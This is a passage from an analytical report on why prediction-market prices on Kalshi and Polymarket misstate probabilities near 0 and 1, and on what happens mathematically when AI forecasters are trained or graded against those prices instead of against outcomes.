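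Before any adjustment, contracts priced at 90 cents or more were underpriced by a further 1.7 cents for every 100 days to resolution. Allowing for the estimated charge reduces this slope by 48% to 88%. The reduction is slightly larger when the charge is estimated on one set of events and tested on another, so it isn't just due to fitting and testing on the same contracts.

The true share is harder to estimate. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt about the outcome raises their estimate of the charge. They also exclude markets whose prices later reversed sharply, though traders couldn't have known in advance which markets those would be. This may make the remaining favorites look more underpriced than they were, especially over long periods, when there is more time for a reversal.

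Their correction divides a favorite's price by a discount factor, but doing the same to a longshot's price increases the error. With a 4% charge, dividing turns a 4.8-cent Yes price into 5.0 cents, which is further from the true 1%. A researcher should instead correct the No price, from 95.2 to 99 cents, and subtract the result from $1.

### Interest on open positions

Suppose the exchange pays interest at a rate i on the value of a position. A No share then returns i on top of its expected payoff, so the hurdle falls from h to h − i:

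p = 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + h − i)

In the original example, interest of 4% cancels the 4% hurdle, so the price can fall to 1 cent. If the trader could instead earn an expected 10% in the stock market, the same interest lowers the stopping point only from 10.0 to 6.6 cents.

An exchange can also pay too much interest. If it pays 4% and traders can earn only 3.5% elsewhere, buying No on a longshot with a true probability of 1% remains worthwhile until the Yes price falls to 0.5 cents. Yes holders earn interest too, and rational traders would buy Yes below about 1 cent, so the price ends up too low only if few people bother to do so.

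The two exchanges currently pay interest on different terms:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate (variable) | 3.50% | 4.00% |
| What earns it | Cash and all open positions | Yes and No shares in selected markets |
| Main condition | Eligible US user with an average monthly balance of at least $250 | The market must be on Polymarket's list |
| Price used to value positions | Last trade, at midnight Eastern time | Midpoint, at a random moment each hour |
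| Paid | Monthly | Daily |

Kalshi offered 4.05% when it introduced interest on positions in October 2024. Polymarket began its payments in 2025, funded them from its own treasury and said they were meant to keep long-term prices accurate. Its list of eligible events, drawn up before the November 2026 midterms, has 13 entries, all political, including the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027.

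The stopping point therefore varies from trader to trader. If the alternative is a 4% bond, a Kalshi user who qualifies for interest will sell a one-year, 1% longshot down to 1.5 cents. A foreign user, or one with $100 in the account, doesn't qualify and will stop at 4.8 cents. Kalshi has also been paying some traders 7% on money backing perpetual futures, which are contracts that track the price of an asset and never expire. A trader who could earn that 7% instead will stop at 4.3 cents, even if the longshot position earns interest.

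Polymarket's rewards could have a similar side effect. Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* explains that a trader can turn $1 into one Yes share and one No share, and turn the pair back into $1 at any time. In a rewarded market, the pair earns 4% whatever the outcome. People who would have left their money idle might then demand at least 4% from every other contract, which would make errors in unrewarded markets larger. Gebele and Matthes raise this possibility but don't see it clearly in the data.

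### Whether interest improves prices

The evidence from real markets is thin. Gebele and Matthes find no upward jump in Polymarket's waiting charge after the rewards began. But the median time to resolution of the contracts behind their estimate also fell, from about 144 days before the November 2024 election to 38.5 days after the rewards started. They also find that near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi, which pays interest on everything, than on Polymarket. That fits the theory, but they call the comparison only suggestive because the exchanges differ in many other ways.

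In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) pointed out in February that no market longer than about a year and a half could yet have paid interest from opening to resolution. Maresca therefore simulated the markets, with ten language models trading in each. The event in each market had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws at that probability. Traders could put spare money into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one paying 10% on average. Maresca ran 100 markets under each of four conditions.

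| Time to resolution | Interest | Average error of the last price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | None | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 2 years | None | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 4 days | 4% a year | 2.0 points | 74% |
| 2 years | 4% a year | 2.1 points | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 points to the error. Interest removed about 83% of that increase and brought most of the money back into the market. Both errors are small compared with the one theory predicts. Maresca extended an earlier model by Antweiler, which put the price of the 5% event at about 11 cents over two years.

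Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. But the hurdle formula gives only an upper limit on the price, about 12 cents in this case, and these traders had little reason to push the price that high because, after 200 draws, most of them would have put the chance within a couple of points of 5%. The simulation suggests that a hurdle causes little error when everyone is well informed. In a real market, where enthusiasts may bid up a longshot, both the error and the benefit of interest could be larger.

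### Sharing collateral between outcomes

An exchange can also lower the cost of waiting by holding less of a trader's money. Kalshi's *Collateral Return* gives an example with three candidates for Secretary of State, of whom at most one can be confirmed. A trader buys No on one candidate for 60 cents and No on another for 70 cents. At least one bet must win, so Kalshi returns $1 immediately and keeps only 30 cents. Traders have to turn this feature on, and it can prevent them from selling the positions later. Kalshi also offers it for nested questions, such as whether a number will exceed one million or three million.

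On some Polymarket events, traders can convert No shares on several outcomes into cash and Yes shares on the remaining outcomes. If exactly one outcome will happen, one No share on each of m outcomes will pay at least m − 1 dollars in total, so traders can get that amount back immediately and only the last dollar stays tied up until the event resolves. Suppose there are seven candidates with almost no chance and one near-certain winner, the event resolves in a year, and traders require a 4% return. If each No share tied up its full price, each longshot could stay at 3.8 cents. With conversion, the seven together can be overpriced by only 3.8 cents, or about half a cent each. The favorite can still be underpriced by 3.8 cents, because buying it ties up money as before.

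Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain contracts do trade closer to $1 on events that allow conversion, and generally closer still when the event has more outcomes. However, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) finds that buyers of Polymarket longshots lose no less on events with shared collateral, which counts against a simple explanation based on locked capital. The two results may be compatible. Gebele and Matthes study contracts that were open for at least two weeks, whereas two thirds of the purchases in the other study are in crypto markets, many of which probably close so soon that waiting costs almost nothing.

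### Minimum prices and price steps

Finally, exchanges limit which prices traders can quote. During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, which ended in April 2025, Kalshi contracts traded in whole cents from 1 to 99. A contract on an event with a 0.2% chance therefore couldn't trade below 1 cent, five times the event's probability. In Polymarket markets with steps of a tenth of a cent, the lowest price is 0.1 cents. The midpoint between the bid and the ask can imply an even lower probability. If a No share has a bid at 99.9 cents and an ask at $1, the midpoint is 99.95 cents, which implies a 0.05% chance of the event.

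The minimum price matters only when it is above the price at which the hurdle stops traders from pushing the price lower. With a hurdle of 4% a year, the price of an impossible event can't fall to 1 cent until about 94 days before resolution, or to 0.1 cents until about nine days before, so smaller price steps would do little for a contract with a year to run. But if a Kalshi trader earns 3.5% interest on the position and could get 4% elsewhere, the price can fall to 1 cent as much as two years before resolution, and the minimum price becomes the tighter limit.

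Steps also force traders to round their quotes, by up to half a cent where prices are in whole cents. Bergring argues that price steps and fees cause Kalshi's favorite-longshot bias, but doesn't measure their effect. Steps could explain why an event with almost no chance trades at 1 cent, but not why one with a 5% chance would trade at 8 cents.

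## How large the errors near 0 and 1 are, and what explains them

The mechanisms described so far could in theory shift a longshot's price by amounts ranging from 0.02 cents, for a maker rebate, to several cents, for a year of locked capital. The measured errors fall within this range, but their size depends heavily on how a study averages them. Buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money in the main study of Kalshi, while the result in the main study of Polymarket ranges from a 19% loss to a 4% gain. Most of these figures correspond to probability errors of 0.2 to 2 percentage points.

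### Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025

Bürgi and colleagues collected trades in 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events. They kept contracts that were open for at least a day, had at least $1,000 of trading and ended with a spread of no more than 20 cents. For each contract, they took the last trade before the market closed, the last trade 24 hours before that, and so on for up to ten days. Each trade has a Yes price and a No price, so this produced 156,986 of each.

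A third of these prices were 10 cents or less, and buyers at those prices lost over 60% of their money on average. Trading fees explain only a few percentage points of that loss. Buyers who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

A large percentage loss on a cheap contract can come from a small error in the probability. If a 1-cent contract pays off 0.3% of the time, its buyers lose 70% of their money, but the price is wrong by only 0.7 percentage points. Bürgi and colleagues also estimate the error directly, by fitting a line to the Yes contracts. In cents,

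payoff − price = −1.736 + 0.034 × price

According to the line, a contract priced at 5 cents pays on average 1.6 cents less than its price, so the event happens about 3.4% of the time. The error is almost zero at 50 cents, and a contract priced at 95 cents is 1.5 cents too cheap. The line can't hold at the lowest prices, because at 1 cent it implies a negative probability.

More trading reduces the error only a little. At closing, a 5-cent Yes contract was about 2.2 cents too expensive in the fifth of contracts with the least trading and 1.5 cents too expensive in the fifth with the most. Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias weakened in 2025, because the line relating pricing error to price became flatter. But that line still implies that a 5-cent Yes contract was about 1.7 cents too expensive, slightly more than in 2024. The improvement was in high-priced contracts, with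 a 95-cent contract going from 2.8 cents too cheap to roughly the right price.

Takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, explain that both averages are negative because they are averages of percentages, not dollars. Before fees, one side's dollar loss is the other's gain. When a 5-cent contract loses, its buyer loses 100%, while the person who bought the other side at 95 cents gains the same 5 cents, which is only 5.3%. The average of the two percentages is −47%.

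*The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, by jonbecker, covers 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025. In its figures the two sides do balance, with an excess return of −1.12% for takers and +1.12% for makers. Contracts at 5 cents paid off 4.18% of the time, an error of 0.8 points, which is about half of what the fitted line gives at that price. The difference may come from weighting, because the busiest markets dominate a count of trades, whereas Bürgi and colleagues take at most eleven Yes prices from any contract.

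### Polymarket to March 2026: three averages

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe study 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 onward. For each purchase in a resolved market, they calculate what the buyer would have earned by holding the share until resolution, excluding fees and liquidity rewards. They call purchases below 10 cents longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more favorites, whether the share is a Yes or a No. The probability error is how often the shares paid off minus their average price, so a negative error means the shares were too expensive.

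| How the study averages | Longshot return (95% interval) | Longshot probability error | Favorite return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each market counts equally | −6.3% (−8.4% to −4.2%) | +0.24 points | +0.28% |
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% (−47.0% to +8.3%) | −0.23 points | +0.83% |
| Each event counts equally | +4.1% (+1.3% to +6.9%) | +0.20 points | +0.39% |

An event here is a group of related markets, such as the contracts on each candidate in an election. An election with 40 candidates counts 40 times in the first row and once in the third. Longshots did worse in events with many markets, so giving events equal weight raises the return by 10.3 percentage points. Longshots also did worse in the events where people spent the most on them, so weighting events by that spending lowers the return by 23.4 points.

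The pooled loss of 19.3% on longshot shares is an error of less than a quarter of a percentage point, because the average share cost only 1.17 cents and paid off about 0.94% of the time. Qin and Yang average over trades instead of shares and find a similar error of −0.23 points for prices below 10 cents. Their average price is 5.2 cents, so this error amounts to a loss of only about 4%.

In the first row of the table, longshots lose money although they pay off slightly more often than their prices imply. This can happen when prices differ between markets. Suppose half the longshot markets trade at 1 cent and pay off 0.5% of the time, and the other half trade at 8 cents and pay off 9% of the time.

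| | Return | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| 1-cent markets | −50% | −0.5 points |
| 8-cent markets | +12.5% | +1.0 points |
| Average | −19% | +0.25 points |

Putting the same amount of money into every market loses 19%, but the prices, read as probabilities, are a quarter of a percentage point too low on average. The probability error is the relevant one when prices are the training target, because the forecaster learns the price and does not buy at it.

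Giving markets equal weight can also make longshots look too cheap even when every price is right. Suppose a contract falls to 8 cents, where 100 shares trade. It then has a one-in-eight chance of recovering to 50 cents; otherwise it falls to 2 cents, where another 100 shares trade. If all these prices are correct, such contracts pay off 8% of the time. But the average price paid below 10 cents is 8 cents in the markets that recover and 5 cents in those that don't, which averages 5.4 cents when markets get equal weight. Longshots therefore appear 2.6 points too cheap. Pooling avoids this because a trade's weight doesn't depend on what happens afterward. The example exaggerates the effect, but it still makes the positive errors in the first and third rows weak evidence that Polymarket longshots were underpriced.

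### Errors at each price

Errors can also cancel out in an average over all prices below 10 cents. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divide the range into one-cent steps and weight markets equally, the error below 10 cents never exceeds 0.53 points, and at the lowest prices its sign changes between neighboring steps. From 4 cents up to 50 cents, shares always pay off less often than their prices imply, and from 50 cents upward they pay off more often.

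The largest errors are in the middle of the price range, at −5.9 points for prices from 35 to 40 cents and +7.3 points for prices from 60 to 65 cents. These errors also depend on the weighting. Qin and Yang average over trades and find errors of only −0.05 points between 30 and 40 cents and +0.47 points between 60 and 70 cents. The first calculation gives thinly traded markets as much weight as busy ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

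On Polymarket, prices near 0 and 1 are at least as accurate as other prices when we measure error in percentage points. Their relative errors can still be large, because an error of half a point is half of a 1-cent price.

### Sports and the other categories

The longshot bias is clear in some Polymarket categories and absent in the largest one. In this table, an asterisk marks results whose 95% interval includes zero.

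| Category | Longshot return, markets equal | Longshot return, pooled | Favorite return, markets equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% | +1.04% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% | +0.64% |
| Culture | −26% | −19%* | +0.74% |
| Tech | −21% | −19%* | +0.82% |
| Finance | −3%* | −72% | +0.09%* |
| Weather | −25% | +25% | +0.50% |
| Sports | +2%* | +18%* | −0.23% |

Sports accounts for 52% of the resolved markets, which pulls the first exchange-wide average toward zero. With markets weighted equally, sports longshots roughly break even and sports favorites are slightly too expensive. The pooled sports figure is almost useless because its interval runs from −75% to +111%. Politics has the most consistent bias, and a forecaster trained on political prices would learn errors that one trained on sports prices wouldn't.

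This also makes the Kalshi results harder to compare with Polymarket's. Kalshi began taking sports bets only in early 2025, so Bürgi and colleagues' sample contains few of them. Leaving them out doesn't change the findings. Bürgi and colleagues reject the hypothesis that prices are unbiased in every Kalshi category, but the errors differ in form. In entertainment, Yes prices are too high throughout the range according to the fitted line, by 2.7 cents at a price of 5 cents and by 0.9 cents at 95. Under the usual favorite-longshot bias, the 95-cent contract would be too cheap.

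### Paying too much for Yes

Bartlett and O'Hara find the same pattern in Kalshi markets about a single person or company, such as markets on whether an executive will say a particular word on an earnings call or whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl. They compare these "single-name" markets with "broad-based" ones on subjects such as inflation, stock indexes and cryptocurrency prices. Their sample has 41.6 million trades and runs to March 2026. To measure the error, they compare the average Yes price over the first 80% of each market's trading, before the outcome becomes obvious, with how often the answer was Yes.

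Yes contracts were overpriced by 4.5 points in the average single-name market and by 0.2 points in the average broad-based one. In single-name markets, the overpricing appears in every ten-cent price range and is greatest in the middle, where contracts priced between 40 and 50 cents paid off only 37% of the time. Including the last 20% of trading cuts the average error to 2.3 points, because prices have moved toward the outcome by then.

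One of these markets was on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. The price stayed near 77 cents until the day of the game, then collapsed when he didn't appear. Makers earned $1.18 million, mostly from people who had bought Yes. A single market proves little about calibration, but many people would rather bet Yes than No on questions like whether a celebrity will attend an event.

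Overpricing of Yes contracts is a different problem from the favorite-longshot bias. If people pay too much for Yes at every price, a 5-cent Yes share is too expensive, but a 5-cent No share is too cheap. These errors partly cancel in a study that groups Yes and No purchases by price, but not in a training set of questions like "Will this happen?", where the recorded price is always the Yes price.

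Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that makers' sales of Yes in single-name markets earned $9.9 million before fees, compared with $4.6 million for makers' trades on both sides. But the profit from selling Yes varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst fifth of markets all resolved Yes. Some of the buyers in those markets probably knew the outcome. Bidding for Yes as well protects makers against such losses, so a maker who wants steady profits has a reason to quote both sides even without a reward.

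### Whether small rewards can move prices

Bartlett and O'Hara also conclude, in a footnote, that Kalshi's Liquidity Incentive Program is far too small to explain why makers do so well. The program pays a fixed daily amount in selected markets and excludes the designated market makers, whereas takers overpay across millions of trades. Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets and 0.82 cents in broad-based ones, before fees and without counting any rewards.

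That conclusion about total profits is reasonable, but rewards may still move prices. In the median single-name market, makers earned $4.48 over the market's life. Kalshi's rewards start at $1 per market per day, so the smallest reward would exceed that trading profit within five days.

Market makers' profits are also a poor measure of how much rewards change prices. If a reward is worth 2 cents per share and makers compete for it by raising their bids 2 cents, their profits stay the same and the bid is 2 cents higher. If they don't compete, they keep the 2 cents and the price doesn't change. Rewards could therefore affect prices most where they affect profits least. Measuring the effect on prices would require comparing rewarded and unrewarded markets, which Bartlett and O'Hara don't do.

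On Kalshi, rewards might reduce the error. Takers in single-name markets buy Yes in 61% of contracts, so makers more often sell it. A trader who thinks Yes is overpriced can earn rewards by posting only asks, as long as other people post enough bids, and the additional asks would push the price down.

### Misjudged probabilities

Bürgi and colleagues explain the Kalshi results mainly through traders' beliefs. In their model, traders disagree, those with the strongest opinions become takers, and takers pay Kalshi's fee. The average belief about an event with true probability π is

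π + β(0.5 − π)

When β is zero, people are right on average, and when it is positive, they pull every probability toward 50%. The model fits the returns best with β between 0.06 and 0.12. At 0.09, the average trader thinks a 5% event has a 9% chance and a 1% event has a 5.4% chance. Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, which is fair in percentage points, but it makes a 1% event seem more than five times as likely as it is.

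With β at zero, the model predicts that makers profit most when they buy cheap contracts. In the data, makers who bought at 10 cents or less lost money. Disagreement and taker fees alone therefore don't explain the results. But the model leaves out price steps, locked capital and subsidies, and if those were included, misjudged probabilities might not be needed to explain the results.

The model is also least convincing near 0 and 1. It assumes that traders' beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, whatever the true probability. For a 1% event, almost a third of traders would therefore believe in a negative probability. Bürgi and colleagues point out that such traders behave like others with extreme views, but the model is still weak evidence of how people judge a 1% chance.

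The errors on Polymarket don't fit this account very well either. If everyone pulled probabilities toward 50%, the errors would be largest near 0 and 1, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find the largest errors in the middle. They add that a general weakness in judging probabilities should also show up in sports.

A related theory is that some people knowingly overpay because they enjoy a small chance of a large win. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that the tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots made 27% of longshot purchases by value in the following month. These accounts lost 22%, while everyone else lost 20%. Even the most experienced fifth of accounts lost 22%, so inexperience doesn't explain the losses either. The losses are too widespread to blame on a small group of gamblers, though many people might each make an occasional longshot bet for fun.

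### Fees, price steps and locked capital

Bergring, who credits the idea to Hegarty and Whelan, argues that the bias is a payment for liquidity. Makers risk being left with an unwanted position, and fees and one-cent price steps keep spreads wide enough to compensate them. But this compensation should lower bids as well as raise asks, so makers should profit from buying longshots as well as from selling them. On Kalshi, makers who bought longshots lost money, so something else had raised both bids and asks.

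Price steps do matter at 1 cent. According to jonbecker, buyers of Yes at that price lose 41% on average, so these contracts pay off about 0.59% of the time. Kalshi's one-cent minimum price could explain that entire error, but not the errors at 5 cents, since prices of 3 and 4 cents are allowed.

The evidence on whether fees increase longshot losses is mixed. When each market counts equally, Polymarket longshots lost 5.2% in markets without reported fees and 13.0% in markets with them. When purchases are pooled, they lost 20.8% without fees and gained 10.0% with them. The bias clearly occurs without fees, but Polymarket introduced them only in 2026 and not in all categories at once, so the comparison is partly between different subjects and periods. Bürgi and colleagues mention that a study by Berg and Rietz found no longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an earlier exchange that charged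 no fees. That exchange differed from Kalshi in many other ways, including strict limits on stakes.

Polymarket longshots also do not lose less on events with shared collateral. They lose 7.8% on those events and 5.9% on others when markets are weighted equally, and 25.8% and 9.8% when purchases are pooled. The two groups also contain different events, and sharing collateral may well reduce errors that would otherwise be larger. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe do not claim that sharing causes losses.

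The overpricing can outlast the next few trades. In one set of longshots that makers bought on Polymarket through posted bids, the shares were trading a day later at an average of 6.6% more than the makers had paid, but by resolution they had lost 36% of the purchase price. Part of the initial gain may come from comparing a maker's bid with later trades at the ask. Still, a researcher shouldn't expect a longshot's price to be more accurate after a day's wait.

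### How much of the error comes from subsidies

None of these studies attributes any of the error to a subsidy or compares prices with and without one. We can use the assumptions from the earlier examples to compare how each mechanism could affect the price of an event with a true probability of 5%.

| Possible cause | Possible change in the price | Evidence from real prices |
|---|---|---|
| People overestimate small chances (β = 0.09) | About +4 cents if the price follows the average belief | Fits Kalshi returns, fits Polymarket less well |
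| Locked capital, one year at 4% | Up to +3.7 cents | Explains 48% to 88% of how underpricing grows with time to resolution for Polymarket favorites |
| Locked capital, ten days at 4% | Up to +0.1 cents | Too small for the Kalshi errors |
| Whole-cent price steps | Up to 0.5 cents either way | Could explain the error at 1 cent |
| Kalshi's fee formula, charged to both sides | About −0.1 cents | Polymarket longshots also lose without fees |
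| Polymarket's old maker rebate | About 0.02 cents | No separate estimate |
| Liquidity reward of $10 a day, with 500 shares a day sold to the maker | Up to +2 cents | No estimate |

The entries can't be added up, because several are upper limits and because locked capital and rewards only sustain an error that has another cause.

The payments described here can't have created the bias in Kalshi's prices, because the bias came first. Bürgi and colleagues find it in every year from 2021 to 2025. The first three of those years came before the market maker terms of March 2024 and before Kalshi paid interest on positions, and the whole sample ends before the reward rules of August 2025. Earlier subsidy programs may have existed, but Griffith documented the longshot bias in 1949 at American racetracks, where no one was paying market makers to post orders.

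Polymarket's eligibility rules allow a rough check of whether rewards cause much of the error. A maker who quotes only one side earns no reward below 10 cents and a reduced reward above it. If rewards caused much of the error, longshots should be more overpriced just below 10 cents than just above it, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that percentage losses are largest around 20 to 25 cents. A fixed reward should also matter most in quiet markets, where the maker buys few shares. With purchases pooled, however, losses on longshots are largest in the markets with the most previous trading, at 29%, compared with 4% in those with the least.

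Both comparisons make it unlikely that rewards cause most of the longshot bias on Polymarket. But they average over all markets, with or without rewards, and Polymarket's reward pools vary in size. A thinly traded 6-cent contract with a large reward could still be several cents too expensive without visibly changing an average over half a million markets.

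## What changes mathematically when a price replaces the outcome

Training or grading a forecaster against prices rewards it for sharing the prices' errors, and more data doesn't remove an error common to all the prices. But outcomes are so noisy that a biased price can be a better training target than outcomes until enough similar questions have resolved. That can take seven questions or several thousand, depending on the size of the error.

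### What a model learns from each target

Let f be the forecast, m the price and y the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Let q be the probability of the event given everything the forecaster knows. *Foresight Arena* includes a short proof that the expected Brier score is

E[(f − y)²] = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, so the best forecast is q. Putting the price in place of the outcome gives

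E[(f − m)²] = (f − E[m])² + Var(m)

Here E[m] and Var(m) are the mean and variance of the price over all questions that look the same to the forecaster. The best forecast is now E[m]. If these prices are too high by b on average, the model learns q + b.

Logarithmic loss gives the same two answers. The loss on one question is −y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f). This is linear in y, so averaging over many questions replaces y with q, and the minimum is at f = q. Levy replaces y with the price in this formula, which moves the minimum to the average price.

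What a model learns about a subsidy therefore depends on its inputs. Suppose liquidity rewards add 2 cents to the price of half the contracts in a group, and nothing in the question or the news reveals which half. The model learns to add 1 cent to all of them. The resolution date, by contrast, is usually in the question, so a model can easily learn the pattern that locked capital produces, in which an unlikely event gets a higher probability when it is a year away than when it is a week away.

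If traders know everything the forecaster knows and price the contract correctly, their prices average out to q over questions that look alike to the forecaster, so any extra knowledge they have doesn't count as bias. Prices can be biased when the forecaster knows something the traders don't. Suppose it finds a report that traders overlooked, which lowers the chance of an event from 5% to 2%. A price of 5 cents is too high given the forecaster's information, even if the market is perfectly calibrated, and training on prices teaches the forecaster to disregard such reports.

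### When the training method changes the answer

These results assume that training minimizes the average loss, but some methods don't do this. Levy trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

That division matters when the targets are outcomes. Without it, each Yes pushes a 1% forecast up 99 times as hard as each No pushes it down. If the true chance is 1%, No is also 99 times as common, so the pushes balance. When the sampled forecasts are close together, dividing by their standard deviation makes the two pushes about equally strong. The forecast then drifts toward zero because No is more common, as it also would for a 30% event.

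Lee and colleagues warn that models trained on outcomes can end up with forecasts near 0% or 100%, and the division could be one reason. It distorts forecasts much less when the model is trained on prices, pulling them toward roughly the median price instead of the average. An experiment that uses this method to compare the two targets therefore partly measures the effect of the division.

Training on both the price and the outcome reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the loss gives weight w to the price and 1 − w to the outcome, the best forecast is q + wb, where q is the true probability and b is the price's bias. With equal weights, a model learns to forecast 2.9% for an event that has a 1% chance and is priced at 4.8 cents, however much data it has.

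The 15-point band described earlier, which runs from the price toward the eventual outcome, rewards forecasts differently. Only a forecast equal to the price counts as right whether or not the event happens. For the event with a 1% chance and a price of 4.8 cents, a forecast of 1% counts as right 99% of the time. An accurate forecast therefore loses little reward, but copying the price still earns the most.

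### How many outcomes a price is worth

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade of variance for bias, and list liquidity among the sources of error in prices. We can calculate when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a forecaster has n comparable questions and estimates q by averaging either their outcomes or their prices. The expected squared errors are

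Outcomes: q(1 − q)/n

Prices: b² + s²/n

where s² is the variance of the random noise in the price. More questions shrink everything except b². If we ignore the price noise, which is usually much smaller than the noise in an outcome, outcomes become the better target once

n > q(1 − q)/b²

The table applies this to errors from earlier sections.

| Source of the error | True probability | Price | Questions before outcomes win |
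|---|---|---|---|
| Locked capital, one year at 4% | 1% | 4.8 cents | 7 |
| Liquidity reward that sustains a 2-cent error | 5% | 7 cents | 120 |
| Kalshi, fitted line | 3.4% | 5 cents | 130 |
| Kalshi, average over trades | 4.18% | 5 cents | 600 |
| Polymarket, error of 0.24 points | 5.24% | 5 cents | 8,600 |
| Polymarket's old maker rebate | 5% | 5.02 cents | 1.2 million |

The maker rebate is not a reason to worry about training on prices. But locking up capital for a year produces a 3.8-point error, which is so large that even a handful of outcomes is as good as the price. The same error matters less for a 50% event, because outcomes are noisier and it takes about 170 questions for them to become more accurate than the price.

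Seven outcomes are enough to match a bad price on squared error, but their average is still a poor estimate. If seven events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 93% chance that none happens and the average is zero. Otherwise the average is at least 14%. An estimate of zero is off by only one percentage point, so its squared error is small, but a model that forecast zero would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity the first time such an event happened. Under logarithmic loss, a model needs either many more outcomes or something else that keeps its forecasts above zero.

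Let N be the number of resolved questions beyond which the average outcome has a smaller expected squared error than the price. With n resolved questions, the combination of the two with the smallest expected squared error gives the average outcome a weight of n/(n + N) and the price the rest, as if the price were worth N outcomes. In the locked-capital example with seven outcomes, weighting the average outcome and the price equally halves the expected squared error of either one alone. In the Polymarket example, 100 outcomes get a weight of only about 1%. N depends on the price's bias, so a researcher who doesn't know the bias can't calculate N.

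Lee and colleagues simulate prices with both random noise and a lasting bias, and also find that outcomes become the better target sooner when the bias is larger. They suggest labeling today's question with a later price. This could greatly reduce the error from locked capital, which in the 1% example shrinks from 3.8 points a year before resolution to 0.3 points a month before. An accurate later price also varies less than the outcome, because some uncertainty remains. In the simulation, later prices could be better targets than both today's prices and outcomes when the number of questions was moderate.

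### What the comparison assumes

The calculation treats the questions as independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average outcome never falls below ρq(1 − q). In the locked-capital example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the number of questions needed for outcomes to do better than prices from 7 to about 20. If the correlation is above 0.15, outcomes never do better, however many questions are added. In the Polymarket example, the same happens at a correlation of just over 0.0001. Real questions aren't all equally correlated, and adding new events helps more than adding contracts on the same event, so it is safer to count elections or games than contracts.

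The questions must also be comparable, with roughly the same probability and the same error in the price. A language model doesn't sort questions into groups and average them. It may learn something about a 1% election question from thousands of questions about other subjects, or it may fail to generalize between two similar questions. The numbers in the table are therefore best read as orders of magnitude.

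### How grading against a price rewards shared errors

To see what happens when the price is the grading target, measure both the forecast and the price from the true probability:

(f − m)² = (f − q)² + (m − q)² − 2(f − q)(m − q)

The first term is the forecaster's own squared error, the quantity a grader wants. The second is the market's squared error, which is the same for every forecaster. The third, the cross term, improves the score when the forecast and the price err in the same direction and worsens it when they err in opposite directions.

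For a forecaster who copies the price, the three terms add up to zero, a perfect score. A forecaster who reports the true probability scores (m − q)², a penalty that grows with the price's error. The table shows four forecasts of an event with a true probability of 1% and a price of 4.8 cents. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score against the outcome | Score against the price |
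|---|---|---|
| 1% (the true probability) | 0.00990 | 0.00144 |
| 1.5% | 0.00993 | 0.00109 |
| 4.8% (a copy of the price) | 0.01134 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.01150 | 0.000004 |

Suppose the true probability of an event is 1%, Forecaster A gives 1.5%, and Forecaster B gives 5%. A's error is half a percentage point and B's is four, but scoring against the price ranks B far ahead of A.

Grading against the price reverses the order of two forecasts when their average lies between the true probability and the price. If the true probability is 1% and the price is 4.8%, a forecast of 5% scores better than one of 1.5% against the price, but worse against the true probability, because their average is 3.25%. If the forecasts were 6% and 10%, both targets would rank 6% first. Prices are therefore adequate for ranking forecasters whose errors are much larger than the market's, but reversals become more likely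 as forecasters approach the market's accuracy.

A reversal on longshots does not necessarily reverse the overall ranking. Suppose A is exactly right on all the other questions, B is off by 5 points on each of them, and the prices on those questions are unbiased. When both are scored against prices, B gains 0.0011 on A per longshot and loses 0.0025 per other question, so B ranks higher overall only if longshots make up more than about 70% of the questions. If A and B are equally good on the other questions, a few longshots are enough to decide the order.

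The cross term can also make a useful correction look like a mistake. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose last step multiplies the log-odds of its forecast by √3, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. On one set of ForecastBench questions, this improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The correction changes a forecast of 4.8% to 0.56%. If the event has a 1% chance, the error shrinks from 3.8 percentage points to less than half a point. But if the market price is 4.8 cents and forecasts are graded against it, the uncorrected forecast gets a perfect score, and the corrected one scores worse than a forecast of the true 1% would.

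Using the price as a benchmark avoids this, because the score is then the agent's improvement over the price, measured against outcomes. An agent that copies the price scores exactly zero, and one that forecasts better than the price has a positive expected score. The drawback is that small improvements take a lot of data to detect. *Foresight Arena* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved predictions, and an improvement of 0.01 requires about four times as many. In the example above, even a perfect forecaster improves on the price by only 0.0014.

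### Why the logarithmic score is more sensitive near 0 and 1

With the Brier score, an error of 3.8 points costs 0.0014 per question whether the true probability is 1% or 50%. The expected cost under the logarithmic score is

q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))

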